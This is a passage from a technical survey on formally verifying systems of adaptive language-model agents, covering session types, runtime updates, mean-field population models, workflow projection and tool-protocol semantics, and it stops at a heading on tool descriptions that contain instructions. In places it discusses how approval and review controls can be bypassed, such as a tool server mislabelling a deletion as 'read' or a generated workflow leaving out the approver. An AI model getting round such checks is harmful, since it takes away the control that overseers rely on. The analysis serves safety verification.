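A session type describes one participant's side of a conversation, including the order of its messages and the type of data in each. This makes it possible to replace one agent without changing the others. *Multiparty Session Types for Safe Runtime Adaptation in an Actor Language* (Harvey, Fowler and colleagues, 2021) presents EnsembleS, a programming language in which a new agent can take over from a running one only if both have the same interface and follow the same session type. The replacement happens at the start of the agent's main loop. In one example, a program finds agents that use a slow sorting algorithm and replaces them with agents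 that use a fast one.

The compiler checks each agent's code against its session type before the program runs. Harvey and colleagues prove type safety and progress for a core version of the language. Agents can also search for partners by session type while running, so a requester could find an approver it did not know before. An approver with a new language model behind the same protocol would pass the check, but one that also asks for a cost centre would fail because the extra messages change its session type.

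Di Giusto and Pérez use session types in a pi-calculus with locations and updates. Each location keeps a count of its open sessions, and an update can happen only when the count is zero. They prove that well-typed processes have no communication errors and that no update interrupts a session in progress. They leave deadlock-freedom and protection against unauthorised updates for future work. Under the zero-count rule, an approver that always has a session open can never be updated, so the company would first have to stop sending it new requests.

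More recent languages make choreographies flexible in other ways. *Choreographic Quick Changes* (Samuelson, Hirsch and Cecchetti, 2025) lets a participant compute during the run who should perform a task, and verifies deadlock-freedom in the proof assistant Rocq. In *Chorex* (Wiersdorf and Greenman, 2025), participants save their state at checkpoints so that they can restart. Bravetti describes a calculus in which participants can issue updates themselves. For example, a buyer and a bank can switch to a new payment protocol. Bravetti only conjectures, however, that the separate programs still behave as the updated choreography prescribes.

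### Updates that nobody has written yet

The algorithms for bounded and eventual adaptation need the complete set of possible updates beforehand. A finite set of updates can still produce infinitely many different systems when applied repeatedly, but it cannot include updates that have not been written yet, which a learning agent may produce. Choreographies and session types avoid this problem by checking each update when it arrives, though they guarantee properties of communication, not recovery from errors.

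An agent that chooses among approved prompts comes closest to meeting the assumption. If the company has approved five prompts for its approver agent, five updates cover every switch among them, in any order and any number of times. The five terms are hard to write because nobody can work out from a prompt exactly what a language model will do. Each term therefore has to allow everything that the code around the model permits. The five terms may then be identical, and the check would cover all five prompts but could not show that any of them is better than another.

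An agent that writes its own tools has no such list. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeepSeek Harness, a system in which models, tools, storage and the agent's main loop are all plugins. The system can unload a plugin while the agent runs, undo its registrations and effects, and load revised code. Agents can also test temporary plugins in memory themselves. Replacing a plugin in this way is close to the update operator `ã{U}`, except that the agent may write U during the run.

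A single permissive update can sometimes stand for all the tools an agent might write. Suppose a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, lets new tools send signals only on `search` and `log`. The following process can do anything such a tool could do:

```
T = !s̅e̅a̅r̅c̅h̅ | !l̅o̅g̅ | !t̅ | !t()
```

The last two parts communicate only with each other, which represents the tool's internal steps. The update `r̃{ r[ • | T ] }` then covers every tool that respects the sandbox. If the error signal stands for an unapproved payment and the algorithm finds no reachable error state, no such tool can cause an unapproved payment. The method cannot prove recovery, because T can take internal steps for ever. Any error that is reachable with T installed can therefore last for any number of steps, and both adaptation properties fail.

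*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* counts a change as evolution of the model only if the model's parameters change, and treats new tools and changes to the execution loop separately. A change to the weights may not require any update in the calculus, because a proof depends less on how an agent learns than on what its surroundings let it do afterwards. For example, the term for the approver that may refuse already covers any weights. But if the model can write and run arbitrary commands, new weights may lead to commands that no earlier version wrote, and the term must allow for all of them.

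### Rice's theorem and its limits

No general checker can decide, for every update an agent learns, whether the update is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

In the purchasing example, no algorithm can decide, for every update, whether the updated agent will ever make an unapproved payment. For any program Z that makes no payments, an update can run Z and then make an unapproved payment. This update breaks the rule exactly when Z halts. If a checker could decide whether every update breaks the rule, it could therefore decide whether any such program halts, which is impossible. An agent that can write arbitrary tools can write this update, so the problem also arises in ordinary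 systems.

Rice's theorem applies to an idealised agent that runs a language model in a loop with tools and unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state, but this is of little practical help because there are far too many states. The theorem also does not apply to a single decision by a language model with fixed weights and a limited input length, because one pass through the network is a finite calculation.

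The theorem rules out only a checker that takes any program as input, always answers, and is always right. Checking becomes possible if any one of these requirements is dropped. The algorithm for unguarded updates handles only systems written in a restricted calculus. A type checker handles ordinary programs but is conservative, meaning that it rejects some harmless ones. A conservative checker could reject any tool with a payment instruction outside the approved path. It would reject the update containing Z without determining whether Z halts, even though the update is harmless if Z runs for ever.

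Conservative checks may reject too many updates. The checker could refuse most of the useful changes that an agent makes to its own code, which would tempt the company to relax the rules. How often this happens is an empirical question that Rice's theorem does not settle. The company can reduce the problem by limiting conservative checks to updates to the trusted part, which can change much less often than the agents around it. The proof about approved payments already covers every update to the requesters, including the one that runs Z.

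## Predicting the average behaviour of large populations

A company that runs thousands of purchasing agents wants to know how often an event occurs, as well as whether it can occur. For example, it may want to know what share of requesters is waiting for approval at any moment, or how far a bad behaviour will spread if agents copy it from each other. Stochastic process algebras attach a probability or rate to each action, so these quantities can be calculated. For very large populations, a few equations can then replace the state graph.

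### Actions with weights and rates

Chris Tofts published the Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems (WSCCS) in 1990. It is a version of CCS in which each branch of a choice has a weight, written nωᵏ. The number k is a priority, and a branch can occur only if no available branch has a higher one. Among the branches with the highest priority, n gives the relative frequency. All agents move in step, with one action each per tick of a shared clock. A resting ant could look like this:

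```
Rest = 9ω : sleep.Rest  +  1ω : wake.Active
```

The ant wakes in one step out of ten on average. Weights multiply when agents run in parallel, so two such ants have a 1% chance of waking in the same step.

Tofts used the calculus to describe social insects. David Sumpter, Guy Blanchard and David Broomhead extended this work in *Ants and Agents* (2001) with a series of models of activity in ant colonies. From one description of an ant, they could simulate the colony, analyse it as a Markov chain (a system whose next step depends only on its present state), or derive equations for its average behaviour.

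PEPA, which Jane Hillston developed in the early 1990s, uses continuous time. Each action has a rate r, and the time until it happens is random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1/r. Here is a requester with rates per hour:

```
Idle    = (order, 0.5).Waiting
Waiting = (answer, 4).Idle + (giveup, 1).Idle
```

The two branches of `Waiting` race each other, and the answer comes first with probability 4/(4+1), or 80%. On average, the wait lasts 12 minutes and the idle periods last two hours, so the requester spends about 9% of its time waiting.

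### NASA's swarm of 1,000 spacecraft

In the early 2000s, NASA looked for a formal method that could predict the behaviour of ANTS, a concept mission to the asteroid belt. In *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues describe a swarm of 1,000 spacecraft of about one kilogram each. About 80% would be workers with a single instrument, and the rest would be leaders and messengers. The planners expected to lose 60 to 70% of the spacecraft. Engineers needed assurance about the software before launch because they might be unable to see or correct errors from Earth afterwards.

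The team was most concerned about emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole swarm that cannot be deduced from the description of a single member. They surveyed many methods and tried four on part of the mission. They chose CSP as a baseline because they had used it before. WSCCS and X-machines (state machines with a memory) had already been used to model emergent behaviour. They included Unity Logic, which describes a program through statements about its states, as a contrast.

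| Method | What it offered | What it lacked for emergent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | Communication protocols, detection of timing errors, model checking | Any means of evaluating it |
| WSCCS | Priorities and probabilities of actions | A memory for changing goals, and tools for more than two agents |
| X-machines | A memory for goals and for a model of the surroundings | Predictions about several agents |
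| Unity Logic | Proofs of correctness | An account of why an agent chooses an action |

Rouff and colleagues thought WSCCS had the greatest potential. Their example is a leader that communicates, reasons or processes data. Sending a message to a worker has weight 50ω², and the weights of all actions with priority 2 add up to 400, so a communicating leader does this next with probability 12.5%. Sending a message in error has priority 1 and therefore never happens. Adding up the actions of each kind gives the probability of moving from one activity to another:

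| From | To communicating | To reasoning | To processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Processing | 0% | 50% | 50% |

After many steps, the leader spends a third of its time on each activity, whatever it did first. This calculation gives all three activities the same priority, although some of the published equations give reasoning a higher one.

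The leader's probabilities do not depend on what any other spacecraft does, so the result describes one leader and not an interaction between many. Rouff and colleagues also argue, from the weights of joint actions, that a swarm of leaders will communicate and reason much more often than it processes. Their table of probabilities contradicts this, because the six processing actions each have a small weight but together take up as much time as communicating.

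Learning makes a population's average behaviour harder to predict. In *A Survey of Formal Methods for Intelligent Swarms* (2004), Rouff, Truszkowski and colleagues point out that spacecraft which start out identical may meet different surroundings, learn different things and develop different goals, so the behaviour of each one, and of the swarm, would keep changing. X-machines can store a changed goal, but none of the four specifications predicts what a spacecraft will learn, and the weights in the WSCCS model are constants.

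The team concluded that none of the methods was enough on its own and proposed combining them. Hinchey, Rash and colleagues later linked the four specifications in *Requirements of an Integrated Formal Method for Intelligent Swarms*, so that a message in the CSP part triggers a change of state in the other three. This makes the description more complete, but a proof still has to deal with the number of spacecraft.

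In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues tried to state the desired behaviour of a swarm in temporal logic. They required that, from some point on, every robot should always be in contact with at least k others. They note that a swarm split into separate groups of k + 1 robots still meets this requirement, so even defining "staying together" takes care.

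Exact calculation of probabilities also quickly becomes infeasible as populations grow. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) reports that probabilistic model checking of detailed robot controllers had been feasible only for fewer than four robots. Simpler models and the counting methods described earlier allow larger populations, but Toro, Philippou and colleagues put the limit of their own exact tools at a few hundred individuals in *Mean-Field Semantics for a Process Calculus for Spatially-Explicit Ecological Models* (2016). They wanted to model the spread of dengue fever, which can involve millions.

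### From agents to an equation

A mean-field approximation predicts the fraction of the population in each state instead of following individual agents. Suppose requesters can mark an order as urgent, and some habitually do so without need. Each requester sees ten orders a day from other requesters chosen at random. A requester without the habit that sees a needless urgent mark copies the habit with probability 8%. A requester with the habit drops it after one day on average.

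Let X of the N requesters have the habit, and let x = X/N. Each of the N − X others sees the habit 10x times a day and copies it 8% of the time. With β = 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 and γ = 1, the events have these daily rates:

```
one more requester has the habit:     β X (N − X) / N
one fewer requester has the habit:    γ X
```

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the expected daily change in X. Dividing by N gives the expected change in x:

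```
βx(1 − x) − γx
```

The actual change is random, but each event moves x by only 1/N. In one day there are roughly N events, some up and some down, and their random deviations largely cancel. What remains is about √N × 1/N = 1/√N, which shrinks as the population grows. In a large population, x therefore stays close to the solution of

```
dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx
```

The equation is the same size for a thousand agents as for a million. Its one approximation is to replace the average of x(1 − x) with the value of x(1 − x) at the average x. These differ by the variance of x, which is of order 1/N.

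A program can derive such equations directly from a process-algebra term. Toro and colleagues do this for a calculus in which individuals communicate by handshakes, and the time the derivation takes does not depend on the size of the population. Suppose 300 requesters are waiting and 100 approvers are free, so 100 requesters get through in the next step. If 60 of the 300 have the habit, then on average 60 × 100/300 = 20 of the 100 who get through have it. The equation for the habit contains this average instead of all the possible pairings.

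### A small change in each agent

If β is less than γ, each requester with the habit passes it on to fewer than one other before dropping it, and the habit dies out. If β is greater, the habit settles at the level where pickups and drops balance:

```
x = 1 − γ/β
```

Now suppose that the requesters adapt and become slightly more likely to copy what they see, with a probability of 12% per mark instead of 8%. This raises β from 0.8 to 1.2. If 10% of requesters have the habit at the start, the equation gives:

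| Day | β = 0.8 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 16.5% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 16.6% |
| Long run | 0% | 16.7% |

Before the change, the company could have shown that fewer than 2% of requesters would have the habit from the tenth day on. After it, that bound is false and the habit never dies out. Yet each requester reacts differently to only 4 in 100 of the needless marks it sees, so someone who tested a single requester might consider the two versions almost equivalent. The bounds on behavioural distance for agents running in parallel still hold, but for thousands of agents they are too close to 1 to be useful. They limit how far small differences can add up, but whether the habit dies out depends on which side of a threshold the population lies.

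### What the theorem guarantees

Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that the approximation becomes exact as the population grows. Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi (2017), in *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations*, state the theorem for agents that have finitely many states and whose next step depends only on the present state of the system. Agents in the same state must be indistinguishable. The theorem also has these conditions:

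- The fractions at the start approach fixed values as N grows.
- The rate of each kind of event, divided by N, depends on the fractions and not on N itself.
- A small change in the fractions changes these rates at most in proportion. Mathematicians call such rates Lipschitz continuous.
- The prediction covers a fixed period, from time 0 to some time T.

If x_N(t) is the random fraction in a population of N agents, and x(t) is the solution of the equation, then with probability 1

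```
the largest gap |x_N(t) − x(t)| over 0 ≤ t ≤ T  →  0    as N → ∞
```

This statement does not give the error for any particular N, but a companion theorem approximates it by showing that the gap multiplied by √N behaves like a random process with a normal distribution. Once the habit at β = 1.2 has settled, the standard deviation of x is 0.91/√N. With 10,000 requesters, the habit's share mostly stays within a percentage point or two of 16.7%. With 100 requesters, the standard deviation is 9 percentage points, more than half the predicted level.

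The fixed period also matters because the equation predicts that the habit persists for ever at β = 1.2. In a real population, all the requesters with the habit may drop it by chance, leaving none to copy it from. If 17 out of 100 requesters have the habit at the start, it dies out after about 43 days on average. In a population of 1,000, this takes tens of thousands of years. The equation therefore predicts the next month well for a large company but poorly for a small team of agents.

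### Checking one agent in a crowd

The company may care less about percentages than about what will happen to a particular agent. In a large population, one agent has almost no effect on the fractions x(t), although they strongly affect it. It therefore behaves almost like a simplified agent that is alone and whose rates change over time with x(t). Bortolussi and colleagues state the corresponding limit theorem, that the probability of the real and simplified agents differing at any time before T approaches 0 as N grows.

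*Fluid Model Checking* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2012) turned this into a verification method. The method solves the equations for the population, inserts the solution into the rates of a single agent, and checks a formula about that agent. For example, a requester without the habit picks it up at rate βx(t), where x(t) is the fraction of the population that has it. If that fraction starts at 10%, the probability that the requester picks up the habit within ten days is 26% for β = 0.8 and 79% for β = 1.2.

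Whether a formula is true can then depend on when it is evaluated. At β = 1.2, if 1% of requesters have the habit at first, a requester has a 28% chance of picking it up in the next ten days. Once the share of requesters with the habit has levelled off, the chance is 86%. The formula "the chance is below one half" is therefore true on the first day and false later, so the method has to track when each part of a larger formula switches between true and false.

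Bortolussi and colleagues measured the accuracy on a model of a computer worm. Each computer in a network is vulnerable, infected or patched, and can catch the worm from another computer in the network or from outside. They computed the probability that a vulnerable computer escapes infection for an initial period and then catches the worm from within the network. They compared the results with 10,000 simulated runs for each network size:

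| Computers | Largest error in the probability | Speed compared with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0159 | 338 times faster |
| 50 | 0.0121 | 380 times faster |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 478 times faster |
| 500 | 0.0041 | 585 times faster |

The probability is around 0.24, so 10,000 runs estimate it with a standard error of about 0.004. With 100 or more computers, the reported errors are no larger than the simulation noise. However, the model suits the method well because every computer is equally likely to contact every other.

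FlyFast is a model checker that applies the same idea in discrete time. Latella, Loreti and Massink (2017) demonstrate it in *FlyFast* on a gossip protocol, in which agents spread new data by exchanging items. At each step, FlyFast multiplies the current fractions of agents in each state by a matrix of transition probabilities, which may depend on those fractions, and then moves the chosen agent according to the same matrix. It generates states only when the formula requires them. Latella (2016) explains in *On Formal Methods for Collective Adaptive System Engineering* that a checker that follows every agent might have to consider as many successors as there are joint states. FlyFast considers at most as many as a single agent has states. For 1,000 requesters, each with or without the habit, this reduces the maximum number of successors from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2.

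*On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking* (2013) proves that, for large enough N, a formula holds in the real population exactly when it holds in the approximation. The result applies only to "safe" formulas, in which no probability lies exactly on its threshold. For example, if the limiting probability is exactly 0.3, "at least 0.3" may be true in the limit and false in every finite population. Even with a safe formula, a company would want some distance from the threshold, because the theorem does not specify how large N must be.

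### Rates that drift within limits

All these results assume that someone knows β and γ and that they stay the same. For agents that adapt, a range is more realistic. Luca Bortolussi and Nicolas Gast, in *Mean Field Approximation of Uncertain Stochastic Models* (2016), let rates vary over time in any way within given limits. They prove that a large population then stays close to some solution of a differential inclusion, which is an equation with a set of allowed slopes at each point:

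```
dx/dt  ∈  { βx(1 − x) − γx  :  βmin ≤ β ≤ βmax }
```

For the habit, the bounds are easy to compute. A larger β always pushes x upwards, so x cannot rise above the solution for βmax or fall below the solution for βmin. If 10% of a large population has the habit at the start and β stays between 0.7 and 0.9, then between 0.4% and 2.3% has it on the tenth day, and the habit later dies out. These bounds hold whether β changes because of a new prompt, retraining, or agents reacting to the spread of the habit.

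Wider limits give weaker guarantees. If the company can promise only that β stays below 1.25, the habit may persist, but apart from random fluctuations its share will not rise above 20%. That bound would still have held after the change from 0.8 to 1.2.

When several quantities interact, testing only the extreme constant rates is not enough, because a rate that switches back and forth can drive the population further than any constant rate would. Bortolussi and Gast use methods from control theory to find the worst case. Any guarantee holds only while the rates stay within their limits, which the company has to check by re-estimating the rates from live data.

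### Conventions among language-model agents

Researchers have recently put populations of language-model agents into situations much like the ones these models describe. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten, and scored if they picked the same one. Each agent was shown its own last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The main experiments used 24 agents, and others used up to 200.

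With each of the four language models tested, the whole population came to agree on one name without central control. A mean-field equation could not have predicted which name. If all ten names are equally common and the agents treat them alike, the equation keeps each name's fraction at 10%. In a finite population, chance determines which name prevails. With 24 agents, 1/√N is about 0.2, so chance has a large effect.

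Some names won much more often than others, although chance alone would have given each about a tenth of the wins. This happened even where a single agent without any history had shown no preference between the names. The preference appeared only when agents responded to a mixture of remembered successes and failures, so testing agents one at a time would have missed it. Tests used to estimate rates have to include the kinds of history that agents acquire in a population.

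Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name. A large enough minority of these agents could overturn an established convention. The size required is another threshold, and it varied between language models, so replacing one model with another can change it.

Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia, in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, which they first posted in 2024, gave agents a choice between two meaningless opinions. The agents took turns. Each saw a list of everyone's current opinion and then stated its own. Let m be the share holding opinion A minus the share holding opinion B. The probability of choosing A followed a simple curve:

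```
P(A) = ½ ( 1 + tanh(b·m) )
```

The number b measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If each agent speaks once per unit of time on average, the mean-field equation is dm/dt = tanh(b·m) − m. Below b = 1, the opinions stay evenly mixed. At b = 1.2, the population settles at about 83% for one opinion and 17% for the other, and a larger b brings it closer to full agreement.

So far this supports the mean-field approach, since one number, b, sums up how a complicated language model reacts to the crowd. But De Marzo and colleagues found that b fell as the group grew. Beyond a certain size, which was larger for more capable models, the group could no longer agree in practice. This dependence on size violates a condition of Kurtz's theorem, which requires rates that depend on the fractions and not on N. A company that measured b with 50 agents and used the equation for 5,000 could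 wrongly predict that the larger group would agree.

### Memory, shared models and uneven contact

The researchers designed these experiments so that agents were interchangeable, forgot quickly and met at random, so the results do not show that the same holds for deployed agents. All agents in a run normally used the same language model. Ashery and colleagues limited memory to five rounds and paired agents at random, while De Marzo and colleagues showed every agent the same information.

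Even a five-round memory is large for a mean-field model. A round has 10 × 10 possible pairs of names, so there are 100⁵, or ten billion, different full memories, and the exact model tracks the fraction of agents with each one. It is accurate only if many agents share each common state. With 24 agents, or even 24 million, this can happen only if they concentrate on a small number of memories. With two names there are 1,024 full memories, which is manageable. For a deployed agent with a long-term store, the modeller again needs a short summary, such as the m of De Marzo and colleagues, and has to test whether it predicts what agents do next.

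Using the same language model makes agents more alike, but it also exposes them to the same disruptions. The 1/√N error estimate depends on agents' random deviations being independent, so that they cancel out. If a provider updates the language model behind all 10,000 requesters, β changes for all of them at once, and a larger population does not average out the change. A population model that sets bounds on β can cover such an update if the new rate lies within them.

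Random contact is the least realistic of the three assumptions. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Marios Papachristou and Yuan Yuan let language-model agents choose their own contacts. The agents tended to prefer popular agents, agents similar to themselves and contacts of their contacts. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) studied about 46,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that activity and popularity were very unequal, as they are among people online. Moltbook's agents had human owners who could tell them what to post, so this is weaker evidence about what agents do by themselves.

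Averages can mislead when contact is uneven. Latella gives the example of a bicycle-sharing scheme with twice as many parking places as bicycles. On average, stations are rarely full or empty, but some are much more popular than others, and those are often full or empty.

The same problem affects the habit. Suppose 10% of requesters are five times as active as the rest, both in reading others' orders and in having their own read, while the average amount of contact stays the same. The threshold then depends on the average of the squared activity:

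```
β × (average of a²) / (average of a)²  =  0.8 × 3.4 / 1.96  ≈  1.39
```

Here a is 5 for a busy requester and 1 for any other. The habit persists because 1.39 is greater than γ = 1, although under the equation for random contact it would die out at β = 0.8. The share of requesters with the habit settles at about 12% overall and 35% among the busy ones.

The company doesn't need to know the contact pattern if it limits what agents read. Suppose each requester reads at most c orders a day from others, and random memory resets, once a day on average, remove the habit. Let p be the highest probability, over all requesters, of having the habit at a given moment. Even if a requester copies every needless mark it sees, it picks up the habit at a rate of at most c·p per day, so p changes at a rate of at most (c − 1)p per day. If c = 0.5, then p is below 1% after ten days, even if every requester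 had the habit at the start. This argument holds for any number of agents, any pattern of contact and any amount of learning about what to copy.

It assumes that requesters get the habit only from each other, and that the choice of orders they read does not depend on who has the habit. A display that puts urgent orders at the top would break the second assumption. The resets also delete anything useful the agents have learned.

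## What has been proved about systems of language-model agents

The theorems about cutoffs, updates and average behaviour apply to any agents that fit their assumptions, whether or not they use language models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also published formal models of systems built from language-model agents, and of the protocols that connect them. These formal models describe the messages, tool calls and approvals around a language model's answer, and treat the answer itself as unknown.

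### Language-model calls as opaque actions

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present a language for describing how a fixed group of agents works together. A developer writes one global workflow, and a procedure called projection derives a separate program for each agent, as with the updatable choreographies. A workflow combines these steps:

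```
msg A(x) → B(y)             A sends x, and B stores it as y
act A: y = f(x)             A applies f to x and stores the result as y
if c @ B then P else Q      B alone decides between P and Q
while c @ B do P exit Q     B alone decides whether to repeat P or go on to Q
```

The function f is an opaque action, which may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a decision by a person. The workflow fixes only the type of the result, such as text or a yes/no value, so a proof about the workflow has to hold for every result of that type, whichever model or prompt produces it. The approver described earlier, which may refuse, is treated the same way.

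### A plan that may need review

The first example of Bollig and colleagues has four participants. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
act Planner: (plan, check) = make_plan(task)
if check @ Planner then
    msg Planner(plan) → Reviewer(plan)
    act Reviewer: critique = review(plan)
    msg Reviewer(critique) → Orchestrator(critique)
else
    act Planner: note = record_no_review(plan)
msg Planner(plan) → Executor(plan)
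act Executor: result = execute(plan)
msg Executor(result) → Orchestrator(result)
act Orchestrator: summary = finalise(critique, result)
```

The planner makes a plan and decides whether a human reviewer should see it. The executor carries out the plan either way, and the orchestrator combines the result with any critique.

The planner sends the plan to the reviewer and then immediately to the executor, without waiting for the review. The two work at the same time, so the critique can affect only the final summary. If executing the plan means paying for a purchase, the company may pay before the reviewer has read the plan, even though the workflow has no deadlock. Projection preserves the order written in the workflow, even a badly chosen one, so a developer who wants the review to come first has to write the workflow that way, for example by having the reviewer pass the plan on to the executor.

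The orchestrator has a different problem, because it cannot observe which branch the planner chose. If it handles messages as they arrive, it may process the executor's result before the critique, but when there is a review, the workflow requires the critique to be processed first.

### How the other agents learn of a decision

The projected programs solve this problem with extra messages. The agent that makes a decision announces it to every other agent that acts in either branch. In the example, the planner announces its choice to the reviewer and the orchestrator, so the orchestrator knows whether to wait for a critique before it accepts the result. The executor gets no announcement, since it does the same thing in both cases.

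Bollig and colleagues use a two-agent loop to show that such announcements are sometimes unavoidable. Agent A tosses a coin each round and continues as long as it gets heads, while agent B performs one step per round. B cannot know how many steps to perform unless A sends it a signal each round.

A simple version of the purchasing system can be written in the same language:

```
msg Requester(order) → Approver(o)
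act Approver: ok = decide(o)
if ok @ Approver then
    msg Approver(o) → Payments(o)
    act Payments: receipt = pay(o)
    msg Payments(receipt) → Requester(r)
else
    (nothing)
```

Projection turns it into three programs:

```
Requester:  send order to Approver
            receive yes or no from Approver
            if yes:  receive r from Payments

Approver:   receive o from Requester
            ok = decide(o)
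            if ok:   send yes to Payments and Requester
                     send o to Payments
            if not:  send no to Payments and Requester

Payments:   receive yes or no from Approver
            if yes:  receive o from Approver
                     receipt = pay(o)
                     send receipt to Requester
```

In the pi-calculus version, the requester waits forever after a refusal. Projection prevents this here by adding a refusal message that the developer did not write. Each announcement also carries a tag that ordinary messages cannot contain, so no agent can confuse an order with a decision.

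Many systems based on session types can project a global protocol only if agents that do not see a decision behave consistently in both branches. The announcements remove the need for this condition, so projection works for every well-typed workflow. They add at most n − 1 messages per decision in a group of n agents.

### Deadlock-freedom, checked in Lean

Bollig and colleagues call a set of local programs deadlock-free if every partial run can be extended to a complete run. They prove that the programs projected from any well-typed workflow are deadlock-free. They also prove that every run of the workflow corresponds to a run of the programs with announcements added, and that every complete run of the programs gives a run of the workflow once the announcements are removed.

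The proof is difficult because agents can move from one part of a workflow to the next at different times. For example, the executor may be working on the plan before the reviewer has opened it. The main lemma shows that the agents still in the first part can always finish it consistently with whatever the others have done in the second. The proof follows the structure of the workflow and never builds a state graph, so it avoids state explosion. The proof assistant Lean has checked all the results.

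Deadlock-freedom in this sense guarantees only that a run can finish. If the approver is waiting for a language model's answer, some complete run exists in which the answer arrives, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will arrive. Bollig and colleagues defer the problem of non-returning calls to future work. They also make no claim about fairness, so a scheduler that never gives one agent a turn does not contradict the theorem.

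The theorem covers only finite runs and assumes that every loop ends. In another of the paper's examples, two language models read a patient's notes and exchange verdicts until they agree on a diagnosis or reach a limit on the number of rounds, in which case the workflow returns "unknown". Without that limit, they could disagree forever, and the workflow would still count as deadlock-free because they might agree in the next round. A single purchase fits this framework, but a purchasing system that is meant to run indefinitely does not.

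The theorem of Bollig and colleagues also requires every agent to run its projected program, on channels that deliver all messages in order. It is therefore weaker in one respect than the proof about approved payments, which allows requesters to do anything. The theorem does not cover a requester that sends an extra message or stops listening after its first.

ZipperGen, the Python implementation, follows the mathematical definitions step by step. The Lean proofs cover those definitions but not the Python code, so an error in the code could still cause a deadlock.

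### Workflows that a language model writes

ZipperGen can also have a language model write a new workflow while the system is running. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax, types and use of variables, then projects and runs it. The theorem applies to every well-typed workflow, including the generated ones.

Bollig and colleagues tested this on a small arithmetic task. A model had to write a workflow in which three calculator agents worked out

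```
(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x)
```

for x = 2 or x = 3. When x is 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions then required the whole result to be 0. Each model had five runs for each value of x, with up to eight attempts per run. After a rejected attempt, it saw the error message and tried again.

| Model | Accepted at once | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
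| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4.1 wrote an acceptable workflow in all ten runs, but four of the workflows gave the wrong result. These four replaced only the fraction with 0 and returned −10. All four errors occurred in the five runs at x = 3.

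These models all came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models. A better model might narrow the gap between accepted and correct workflows but would not close it, because the checks cover a workflow's form, not its purpose. As with updates to a choreography, a workflow without the approver would still pass.

The company can limit this risk through the list of actions it supplies. By default, a generated workflow can use only the actions on that list and cannot contain branches or loops. If `pay` is not on the list and no listed action makes payments internally, no generated workflow can make a payment.

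### Tool calls in the pi-calculus

A workflow hides each tool call inside an action. Schlapbach (2026), in *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols*, models the calls themselves, using terms based on the pi-calculus. The paper compares the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a research framework in which a dialogue system learns to use a new service from a written description of it. A mapping translates each SGD service into an MCP tool:

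| SGD service | MCP tool |
|---|---|
| Name | Name |
| Description in ordinary language | The same description |
| Required and optional inputs | A schema listing the same inputs |
| Flag showing whether a call needs approval | No counterpart |

Schlapbach's main theorem states that every SGD service is bisimilar to its translation into MCP. Translating a tool back does not recover the original service, however, because the approval flag is lost. The reverse mapping is also undefined for some parts of MCP, such as passive documents and capability negotiation, which SGD lacks.

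A translation can lose information and still be bisimilar to the original service, but only because Schlapbach's rules treat approval as a condition on the `execute` step, not as an action. For example, two versions of a flight-booking service that differ only in whether a booking needs approval translate into the same MCP tool. If each is bisimilar to that tool, they are bisimilar to each other, so the approval requirement makes no difference to behaviour in the model. If approval were an action, one version would have to perform `approve` before `execute`, and the MCP tool could not match it.

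Bisimilarity compares only the actions that the modeller has chosen to label. If the modeller does not label approvals, the comparison leaves out the property that matters most to the purchasing company.

The theorem itself also needs correcting. Schlapbach uses a strong form of bisimilarity, in which one step must match one step. An MCP tool takes an extra internal step to validate its inputs, so matching SGD with MCP requires weak bisimilarity, which ignores internal steps. MCP validation may also reject inputs that SGD accepts, because the SGD rule checks only that every required input is present, while an MCP schema can also list permitted values. For example, a booking from an unlisted airport would go ahead in SGD and fail in MCP.

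Schlapbach proposes an extension, MCP+, in which each tool declares its side effects, whether it needs approval, how it can fail and which other tools must run first. A tool that writes or deletes data then waits for an `approval` message before it executes, and this order follows directly from the process term. This is an improvement, but it depends on honest declarations, because a server that labels a deletion as "read" avoids the approval step.

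The paper also claims that MCP+ and SGD match exactly in both directions. The definitions do not support this, since a tool marked "delete" ends up marked "write" after it is converted from one to the other and back.

All these proofs were done by hand, without a proof assistant. They cover one agent and one server, and they assume that tool descriptions never change. Schlapbach lists machine-checked proofs, groups of agents and changing tool definitions as future work. Changing tool definitions matter most for adapting agents, because MCP servers can change their tools while agents are using them.

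### Tool descriptions that contain instructions

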